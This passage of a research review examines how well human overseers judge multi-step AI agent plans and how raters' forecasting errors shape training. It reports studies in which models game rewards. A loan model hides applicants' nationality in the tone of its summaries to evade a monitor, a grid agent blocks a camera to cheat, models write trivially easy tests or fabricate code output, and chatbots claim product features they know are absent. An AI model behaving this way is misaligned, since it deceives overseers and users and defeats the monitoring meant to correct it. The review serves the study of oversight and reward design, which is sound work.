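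Not knowing what customers would order doesn't fully explain why players did badly. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all players how demand varied and removed the other usual operational causes of the swings, but orders still swung more and more widely up the chain. The problem also appeared in an earlier game with one player instead of four, which Sterman also described in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989). Each player made the investment decisions for a simulated economy, with perfect information and no time limit. Players again produced large cycles and failed to allow for investments they had already started.

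In *Effects of feedback complexity on dynamic decision making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) had people manage a stock of goods under different delays and with different strengths of feedback from their own decisions. Participants performed worse as the delays grew longer and the feedback stronger.

### Controlling a system and judging a plan

The beer game tests how well people control a system, while an overseer often has to judge someone else's plan for controlling one. Judging is easier in some respects, because an overseer can read the plan and work through an example on paper, while a player has to decide every week with little time and little information about the rest of the chain. But a player sees the results of earlier decisions and can correct them, and Sterman points out that even a player who overreacts will eventually do so. An overseer who approves a plan decides once and may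 not see the result until the agent has finished.

Skill at one task also poorly predicts skill at the other. In *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies and stressed an earlier finding by Kopainsky and Saldarriaga that understanding a system does not predict performance in it, and performance does not predict understanding. O'Neill and colleagues also cite work by Gary and Wood in which people with more accurate ideas about a system made better decisions, so the two are not entirely unrelated. But 86% of the students who started Sterman's course had already played the beer game, and having played it made no difference to how well they answered questions about stocks.

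The tenfold costs, the swings and the neglect of placed orders are therefore evidence only about control. So are the results of Croson and Donohue, the investment game and the experiment by Diehl and Sterman. They apply most directly to a reviewer who steers an agent while it works. Suppose the old database slows down during the migration, and she tells the agent to halve the size of its batches. The agent first finishes the batches it has already queued, so the database stays slow for ten minutes, and she tells the agent to halve the size again. The batches end up a quarter of their original size when half would have been enough.

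In the bathtub and department store tasks, participants judged how a stock changed by looking at flows they did not control, as a reviewer has to do with an agent's log. These results are more relevant to approving plans than those from the beer game, but the tasks contain no delays or feedback.

The beer game included one test of judgement. After play ended, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed, and most blamed the customers for their own poor results. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings. The wave was a reasonable guess for a factory player, who saw only the distributor's orders, which did swing. Someone with the complete record of the game could have seen that customers' orders rose once and then stayed the same.

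A reviewer with a full trajectory still has to work out what caused what. Suppose a payment service is busy and returns an error, and the agent retries every few seconds. The retries pile up in the service's queue and cause more errors. The trajectory then shows a service that fails repeatedly, and a reviewer could easily blame the service for a problem that the agent is making worse.

Delays are even harder to spot in a plan, before there are any results. The plan for the retailer's new website might include the rule "every minute, if the site is slow, start two more servers". If the site needs four more servers and each takes five minutes to start, the agent will have started twelve by the time the first four are running. No player in the beer game had to assess another player's rule, so we can't infer from it how many reviewers would notice this problem. A reviewer could find it by writing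 out the first six minutes, but only if she thought to ask how long a server takes to start.

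## Experiments with people who review agents

The evidence so far comes from tasks involving marbles, savings accounts and beer. The third premise is that people make the same misjudgements when they review agents, and since 2025 several research groups have studied people doing such reviews. Reviewers in these experiments miss a lot, but it is much less clear that this is because they misjudge how errors compound.

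### Plans that looked right

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now outdated. It wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome.

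The trust figures in the table combine the two groups that could not edit the plan (127 people). The last two columns compare the group that could do neither with the group that could do both.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, full involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
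| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, 87% of these participants trusted the flawed plans, the same share that trusted the correct ones. He and colleagues suspect that the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

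However, even a reviewer who judged every plan correctly would often have been wrong about the outcome. The credit card plan had a flaw, but the agent still got the right result in 78% of the runs without human involvement. The trip plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Over the whole experiment, the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases with a perfect plan.

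Participants' edits repaired some plans and damaged others. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the system always dropped one of them because it turned each step into a single action. When participants could edit this plan, between 10% and 13% of runs succeeded instead of none. But participants also edited the correct plan for the alarms, which reduced the success rate of unsupervised runs from 95% to 75%. If every flawed plan gained 10 percentage points from editing and every correct plan lost 20, editing would raise the overall success rate only if more than two thirds of plans were flawed.

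The experiment provides little evidence about long plans, since each task took only a few actions. The three flawed plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskiest, so it is hard to separate the effects of a plan's quality from those of the stakes. To spot the flaw in the currency plan, participants had to remember a formatting rule from a tutorial, which has little to do with foreseeing consequences.

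In a smaller experiment, steps did depend on one another. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. In these plans, a step that has the robot leave room 1 fails if an earlier move took it to room 3. A language model wrote plans that were correct half the time, and participants judged 76% of them correctly. So people can often follow the links between steps when a plan spells out every move and they know the rules.

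Participants trusted a conventional planning program, which was always right, far more than the language model. When they could ask the model to rewrite a plan from a chosen step, their trust rose and their accuracy fell to 69%, but both changes could be due to chance. With explanations, accuracy rose to 88%, but this gain is less impressive because the explanations stated whether the plan was right and participants read them before deciding. Participants without explanations had to decide before being told whether the plan was right.

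### Defects that passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing finished work. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. Participants had to make the code pass the checks before submitting it, but they knew the checks covered only basic functions.

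In one task, the agent wrote code to add up customers' charges and subtract their refunds. The defective version ignored refunds, so a fully refunded customer would still appear to owe the full amount. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

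| Stage | Attempts that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. In most of the failed attempts, they never saw evidence that anything was wrong, so they were not recognising an error and then underestimating how it would compound. In five attempts, they had the evidence but misread it.

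Most participants who missed a defect were confident in the code. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%), they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Attempts in which participants recognised the defect took almost twice as long as the others (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though they presumably spent some of that time repairing it.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

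A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a reviewer who catches an agent's mistake at step 20 may be less careful again by step 22.

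According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read step-by-step records of an agent's work missed small errors with large effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues had people watch agents use websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with boxes ticked in advance. The agents avoided more of the traps under supervision, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and the work was mentally demanding.

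### One dangerous command

Reviewers who approve single actions do even worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check that now screens actions in Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

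Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit is the obvious explanation, but testers who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth request.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check the default in its own product. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and someone whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. Anthropic's article also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

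Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of an experiment, but users had chosen between manual approval and the automatic check themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

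The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of the third premise, because testers could see the danger in the command itself without knowing what earlier steps had done or what later ones would do. The 13.6% figure is evidence about attention, and it would be just as bad if errors never compounded.

In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of its single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a rejection rate doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 40 of 100 plans are faulty. One reviewer rejects 39 of the faulty plans, and another rejects 39 plans at random. Both have the same rejection rate, but the second catches only about 16 of the faulty plans. People also reject sound plans because they wanted something else.

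The two rates also cover different amounts of work, since a plan describes a whole job and a request only one step. If users had an independent 3% chance of rejecting each request, they would have a 39% chance of rejecting at least one of the first 16, and an 84% chance of rejecting at least one over the 60 steps of the retailer's migration. The low rate for single requests therefore does not show that users interfere less with a whole run than with a plan.

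### Approval as a habit

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of habit outside the laboratory by examining 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged code that agents had submitted to public software projects over about seven months. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

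Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' submissions had not become shorter either. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than well-founded trust, because a reviewer who had learned to trust an agent could approve more of its code but would still inspect it as closely.

Better code from the agents could also explain the rise in approvals and the drop in comments, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. Developers updated the agents during the period. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation.

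*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. It therefore warns agent developers not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a sign of a lasting preference. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them.

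### Skills that fade with use

Using agents may also have effects on reviewers that last longer than tiredness. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases in which they have to step in.

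In the retailer's case, when the agent carries out every migration, the head of IT does none herself and gradually forgets which fields the sales staff misuse and how the billing software fails. As plans become harder for her to judge on their content, she relies more on how fluent they are and intervenes less, which gives her even less practice. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers who count her approvals as successes may train agents to write plans that are easy to approve.

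Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a job she has to keep track of. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They accept that better explanations and logs help, but don't think these would solve the problem, because people need critical judgement to use them, and this is one of the abilities Mitchell and colleagues expect to fade.

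The argument is plausible, but it is made in a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from older kinds of automation and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did. But they compared different people in a single session, so their result cannot show whether anyone's skills had declined. A proper test would follow the same overseers for a year or more.

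If Mitchell and colleagues are right, overseers will miss more errors, whether or not the errors compound. Skill also bears indirectly on the third premise, because a head of IT who no longer remembers how earlier migrations went wrong will have to rely on the kind of reasoning that people do badly in laboratory experiments.

### Other reasons for missing an error

Reviewers in all these experiments could have missed errors for reasons other than misjudging how errors compound. Anthropic's testers may not have read the command. Some of the less skilled programmers probably read the code without understanding it. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort.

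A reviewer may also lack the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script. The head of IT has this problem at step 30 of the migration.

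The remedy depends on the cause. Fewer requests might help an inattentive reviewer, and a list of affected files might help an uninformed one. Neither would help a reviewer who reads every line and concludes that the plan is reliable because each of its sixty steps is.

Most of these experiments plant a single error and record whether anyone finds it, which does not test how people judge compounding. Finding or missing the refund defect does not show whether a participant could estimate how many invoices it would spoil in a month.

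No published experiment seems to have varied only the number of steps in an agent's plan, or only the extent to which later errors depend on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues deliberately gave their robot plans similar numbers of steps. He and colleagues used tasks that differed in risk, complexity and plan quality all at once. Two other studies come somewhat closer.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in an AI's written reasoning depend on which earlier steps. They had two AI models solve simple maths problems in writing, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded whether a later sentence changed. Eighty people then read the texts and tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed a given later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with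 25% for guessing.

Reviewers who cannot see which steps depend on which will struggle to judge how errors spread, but this test measured an unusual kind of dependence. In one question, the correct answer was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. The remark had no logical bearing on the later sentence, and its wording had only influenced what the model wrote next. The links in the migration are more concrete, because step 30 runs a script that step 12 produced, and anyone who opens the script can see the connection.

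Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Some had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. The "what if" questions, which are closer to tracing an error through a plan, worked less well, although people in a separate set of interviews found them more helpful. The study did not vary how far an error would spread, and it used writing tasks, where mistakes are easier to repair than in a database.

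An experiment could separate inattention from misjudged compounding by varying both the length of a plan and the stated reliability of its steps. Suppose reviewers see plans of 10 or 60 steps, learn that each step has an independent 99% or 90% chance of being right and that nobody can repair an error, and estimate the chance that the whole plan succeeds:

| Reviewer | 10 steps at 99% | 60 steps at 99% | 10 steps at 90% | 60 steps at 90% |
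|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines the risks correctly | 90% | 55% | 35% | 0.2% |
| Averages the steps | 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Does not read the plan | same guess | same guess | same guess | same guess |

If an experimenter varied only the length of the plan, the last two reviewers would look alike, because neither would change her estimate. Of the two, only the one who averages responds to the reliability of the steps. A second experiment could plant the same error in two plans, let later steps reuse the faulty result in only one of them, and ask reviewers how much damage they expect by the end of each. Reviewers who understand how errors spread should expect more damage in the plan that reuses the result.

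Many current systems may not run long enough for the difference to matter much. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a reviewer who averages the steps' chances of success overestimates the chance that all ten succeed by about nine percentage points. Over sixty steps, the overestimate is 44 points.

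### When practice should help

Reviewers might learn to judge long plans through experience, as other professionals learn to judge what they see often. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, came from opposing traditions, one that studied errors of judgement and one that studied the skill of experienced professionals. They agreed that such intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that expertise requires immediate and accurate feedback on a predictable task.

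Reviewers of single commands work in a fairly predictable environment, since a command that deletes a folder does so every time. But nearly all the commands they see are harmless, so a reviewer who approves them unread almost always gets the same result as one who studies each command, and finishes sooner. Reviewers can therefore learn from experience to stop reading, which fits the decline that Anthropic found over a session.

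The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues got better feedback, learning after three tasks how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of those checks led them to the defect. One participant said failing a task had made him suspect a trap, so some of the improvement may have come from suspicion rather than skill. The programmers' average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

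Differences in feedback may also explain why programming skill helped these participants and experience with agents did not. People who write their own code soon find out when it doesn't work, while people who accept an agent's code may never learn of a silent defect, or may learn of it long after they have forgotten the review.

Conditions are worst for someone who reviews whole plans. The head of IT sees few migrations and learns weeks later that a parcel went astray. She can learn little about her judgement from one outcome, because a perfect plan can fail in execution and a flawed one can succeed. Suppose she thinks plans like the retailer's succeed 90% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. One success would give her no reason to change her mind. After ten such plans she would probably notice her mistake, because at the true rate nine or more would succeed only about 2% of the time,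 but she may never review that many.

In an experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants given feedback revised their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers who miss the errors would get a break, a different task or more training. Companies could use this method to give reviewers of single commands some of the prompt feedback they lack. But isolated planted errors would teach reviewers to look for errors and teach them little about how errors add up.

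To learn to judge how likely a whole plan is to succeed, reviewers need examples with known results. A company that keeps records of finished runs could show its head of IT sixty old plans, ask her to estimate each one's chance of success, and tell her the result immediately after each estimate. Similar practice helped students in the whisky experiment by Juslin and colleagues, but they could see the risk of every step. Her practice would be less controlled, and it would go out of date whenever the developer released a new model that made different mistakes.

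## Training agents on human forecasts of consequences

A reviewer may eventually find out whether her estimate of a plan was right, but a rater usually doesn't, because developers collect her rating and train on it long before the work has had its full effect. When a rater scores the retailer's migration on the afternoon it finishes, she is predicting how well the new database will serve the company over the coming months. Her score is a foresight judgement, which she makes before she knows the consequences, whereas she makes a hindsight judgement after seeing real or simulated consequences.

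The fourth premise of the worry about oversight was that training depends on judgements like these, so a mistaken forecast can change what the agent learns.

### What training does with a mistaken forecast

Suppose a rating R is the sum of the work's real value U and the rater's error B. Training raises R, whether the increase comes from U or from B. If U and B are independent and vary in the same way across attempts, an attempt rated two points above average is, on average, one point better in real value. The other point is the rater's error, but the agent still improves.

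Training does real harm when the same feature raises B and lowers U. One agent might merge every pair of customers who share an email address, while another lists the doubtful pairs for someone to check before merging. If the tidier database adds three points to the rater's error, and the wrong merges take two points off the work's real value, merging raises the rating by one point while making the work worse, so training would favour it. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for behaviour that its designers would not want, and it can happen without any intention to deceive.

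### Outcomes, steps and whole plans

How much a rater has to forecast depends on what she rates.

| What she rates | What she has to forecast | Where compounding enters |
|---|---|---|
| The finished work | What happens after the run | Damage that spreads or accumulates later |
| Each step | What the step will lead to | The links between steps, and the way developers combine the scores |
| A plan | The whole run and what follows | Every part of the forecast |

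When an overseer rates finished work, most of the compounding has already happened, so she doesn't need to calculate it. But the agent learns less from each rating. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls this outcome supervision, in which a learner can infer whether a step was valid only from the final result. If 1% of steps go wrong and errors aren't repaired, only about one in 400 attempts at a 600-step task would contain no error. An agent rewarded only for flawless runs would hardly ever receive a reward.

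Theoretical results give different impressions of how serious this problem is. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from step ratings, up to polynomial factors of the task's length. Those factors can be large. For a 60-step task, a quadratic factor is 3,600. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs a case with two actions and fully predictable results in which learning from outcome ratings still requires extra data, because a single score compresses the information about all the steps. Both results concern how much data a learner needs, but more data would not correct a rater's bias, because the additional ratings would share it.

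Under process supervision, raters score every step. The agent learns where it went wrong, but an expert has to read every step of every trajectory. Labeling steps at intervals takes less work. A rater who checked every tenth step of the migration would give six labels instead of 60. According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all the research they surveyed on step-level rewards is about obtaining them without human labels.

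Human step labels are not especially reliable either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on the steps of maths solutions. Models that learn to predict step scores can also reward an answer's wording. In one study, 43% of the reward that a model had gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers.

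A rater who scores single steps still has to forecast, because whether the duplicate rule at step 12 is a good step depends on what the later steps do with it. Even if every step score is correct, developers can get compounding wrong when they combine the scores. If they add the scores, a migration with 59 good steps and one fatal step gets 59 points out of 60, which is the same mistake a person makes by averaging. The migration gets zero if they multiply the scores or take the lowest one.

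Raters of whole plans have to forecast the most. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model trained to write research plans by scoring its plans against rubrics, or lists of requirements. Experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, but found them slightly more complex and less clear to execute. The experts graded leniently, counting a requirement as met even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. By this standard, the trained model's plans met 79.8% of requirements and the original model's met 73.8%.

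A plan that scores 80% can still be weak. If a plan has ten necessary requirements and meets each independently with a probability of 79.8%, it meets all ten only 10% of the time. At 73.8%, it meets all ten 5% of the time. The training would still have improved the plans, but a rater who read "80%" as the chance of success would be far too optimistic.

Another weakness of rubrics is that a model can earn a reward by paraphrasing the question when the question and the criteria come from the same part of a scientific paper. To prevent this, *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes the question from the paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. This makes the score harder to earn by paraphrasing, but the score is still a prediction of how the plan would turn out.

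### Showing raters the consequences first

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters simulated consequences so that they don't have to forecast them. They define two ways to value an interaction with an AI system. The foresight value is the benefit a person expects from her own behaviour, given what she believes after the interaction. The hindsight value is the benefit that a world model predicts from the same behaviour by simulating what would happen next.

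The two values differ in what the AI system can influence. If a shop's chatbot persuades a customer that a television has 8K resolution, her foresight value counts it as an 8K television. The hindsight value also assumes that she buys it, but uses the world model's prediction of what she will find when she plugs it in. The chatbot can influence whether she buys the television, but not its resolution.

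Training then works as follows:

1. The system draws a situation, such as a customer with one firm requirement and three products to choose from.
2. The AI system answers the customer's questions.
3. A real or simulated customer decides what to buy, if anything.
4. The world model simulates the result without seeing the conversation.
5. A rater who has seen the result judges the service, and the training algorithm uses her judgement in the usual way.

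The simulation has to run long enough to include the damage. If benefits arrive at each time step, lie between r_min and r_max, and count for a factor γ less with each further step, then stopping after N steps can distort the comparison of two AI systems by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Suppose a database yields between 0 and 1 points of benefit a week and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the discounted total is at most 10 points. The comparison could be off by 6.6 points at N = 3, but only by 1.1 at N = 20. A simulation of the first few weeks could easily leave out most of the misdirected parcels. The bound also holds only if the simulation is accurate.

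Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised customers on products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see eight features of each option, while the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that did not meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A purchase that met the requirement scored the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid.

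In the shop, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71 because its advice usually led customers to buy the wrong thing. Training on hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. The world model didn't need to be very good, since utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model also served as the world model.

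Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Training | Rating before the result (1–5) | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
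| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart before they knew the result. A developer who collected only the ratings they gave at that point would have slightly preferred the worse chatbot.

The human study supports the method, but the chatbots were small Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters, and a larger Llama model replaced human raters during training. In a separate check, that model preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. This suggests it was a fair substitute for human raters in a simple shop, but provides little evidence about how people would rate a migration.

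Hindsight can also miss mistakes. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot with hindsight training said only a $950 model was suitable, although a $770 model also qualified. The buyer would see that the racks adjusted and be satisfied, because nothing in the simulated result revealed the cheaper machine. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so hindsight could not reveal a good purchase they had missed. An agent that refused a useful task might escape criticism for the same reason.

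In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later tested the shop models while controlling what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. When the chatbot had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training on immediate ratings and 84.5% afterwards. When it knew that the feature was missing, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Its internal estimates of the truth had not worsened to the same degree, so it had mostly stopped reporting what it knew.

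This test used the same small models in the same shop. No published test seems to have applied hindsight simulation to agents on tasks of dozens of steps. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not capture the causes and effects in a process with many stages.

### Approval without consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach by keeping the consequences of an agent's actions out of its training. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps that would not have earned it separately. These hacks can be hard to spot because each step may look harmless.

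In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step i that maximises the sum of all rewards from then on:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.

Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, it maximises only

rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval).

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She may look as far ahead as she likes, but she must not base her estimate on what the action led to. The agent can therefore learn long plans if an overseer can see, at each step, why that step is a good idea.

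An agent has an incentive to control something if it could increase its reward by controlling it directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has this incentive only for the state that its current action brings about and the two rewards for that action, while an ordinary agent has it for every later state and reward. In the migration, a MONA agent would gain nothing from a trick at step 12 whose benefit came at step 50, unless the overseer already approved of the trick at step 12.

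Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer, and it might find a hack by chance even without an incentive to look for one. MONA also doesn't address reward hacking within a single step.

MONA was tested in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on a separate set. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set.

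The second experiment was set in a loan office. A model had to summarise each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, which a monitor penalised, and then decide from the summary alone. The decision marked correct in the data matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time, so the model could do better by cheating. With ordinary training, it encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it decided about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

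The third was a small grid, monitored by a camera, in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in a second box and score twice. It lost a hundredth of a point per move and an episode lasted at most 50 moves, so cheating raised its total score whenever it had time to do so. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked reference results in which ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs. In the same results, an agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9% of runs.

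The overseer's approval doesn't have to be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to it in the grid, the agent became less reliable if it considered only its next move. But even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon at which it did the task well without cheating. In theory, MONA matches the best possible strategy if approval is ideal, and does at least as well as an expert if approval reflects that expert's true prospects. Neither the experiment nor the theory covers an overseer who consistently misjudges those prospects.

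Heath also replaced the perfect approval with the output of simple models that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best of these runs showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. These were mostly single, short runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they don't show whether learned approval would work with more training.

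### Random noise and shared bias

Random errors push some ratings up and others down, so they largely cancel out over many ratings. If a checker randomly accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to 1 − *a* − *b* of what it would be without errors. When both error rates are 20%, 60% of the difference remains, and the main effect is that the agent learns more slowly.

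Gupta and Joshi report that a model improved from 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 76% when all the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

An error that depends on some feature of the work can do much more harm than a random one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to do sums with decimals and built faults into the program that checked the answers. Random errors only delayed learning. A fault that rejected right answers in a common format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid the format. But when the checker accepted any answer that was close enough, the models' accuracy stopped improving early.

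When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models learned to write computer code and then make up its output. Accepting any answer that contained "Certainly" did less damage, because models could put the word in front of otherwise correct work. The result depended mainly on how common the favoured behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to go with correct answers. Results were worse when the checker tolerated errors on only one side of the right answer instead of both, although it accepted fewer wrong answers at first.

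These checkers were programs, but a bias that raters share is also systematic, because it depends on features of a plan that the agent controls. Suppose raters judge a plan by the average reliability of its steps, and the agent can write the migration plan in three ways. The added check finds and repairs any earlier error 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing.

| Plan | Average reliability of its steps | Chance of success |
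|---|---|---|
| 60 steps at 99% | 99% | 55% |
| The same, plus the check | 98.7% | 91% |
| The same, plus 60 trivial steps that cannot fail | 99.5% | 55% |

These raters would give the best plan the lowest score, because the check is less reliable than the steps it protects. Training on their ratings would teach the agent to leave out checks and pad its plans. By analogy with the decimal sums, padding would only waste effort, but leaving out checks would make the work worse.

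Raters with exponential growth bias would teach the agent to put off repairs. In the earlier example, the number of corrupt records starts at ten and grows by 20% per step. Suppose that stopping to repair them does as much harm as 100 corrupt records would. A rater who ignores compounding expects 40 more over the next 20 steps, instead of 373, and prefers that the agent carry on. If she rates only the plan, the agent learns to leave the repair until the end.

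If she instead rates every step and can see the current total, her projection grows with it. After six steps, she sees 30 corrupt records, expects another 120, and begins to favour the repair. Frequent ratings therefore limit the harm from this bias, although the agent still learns to wait until the damage has tripled.

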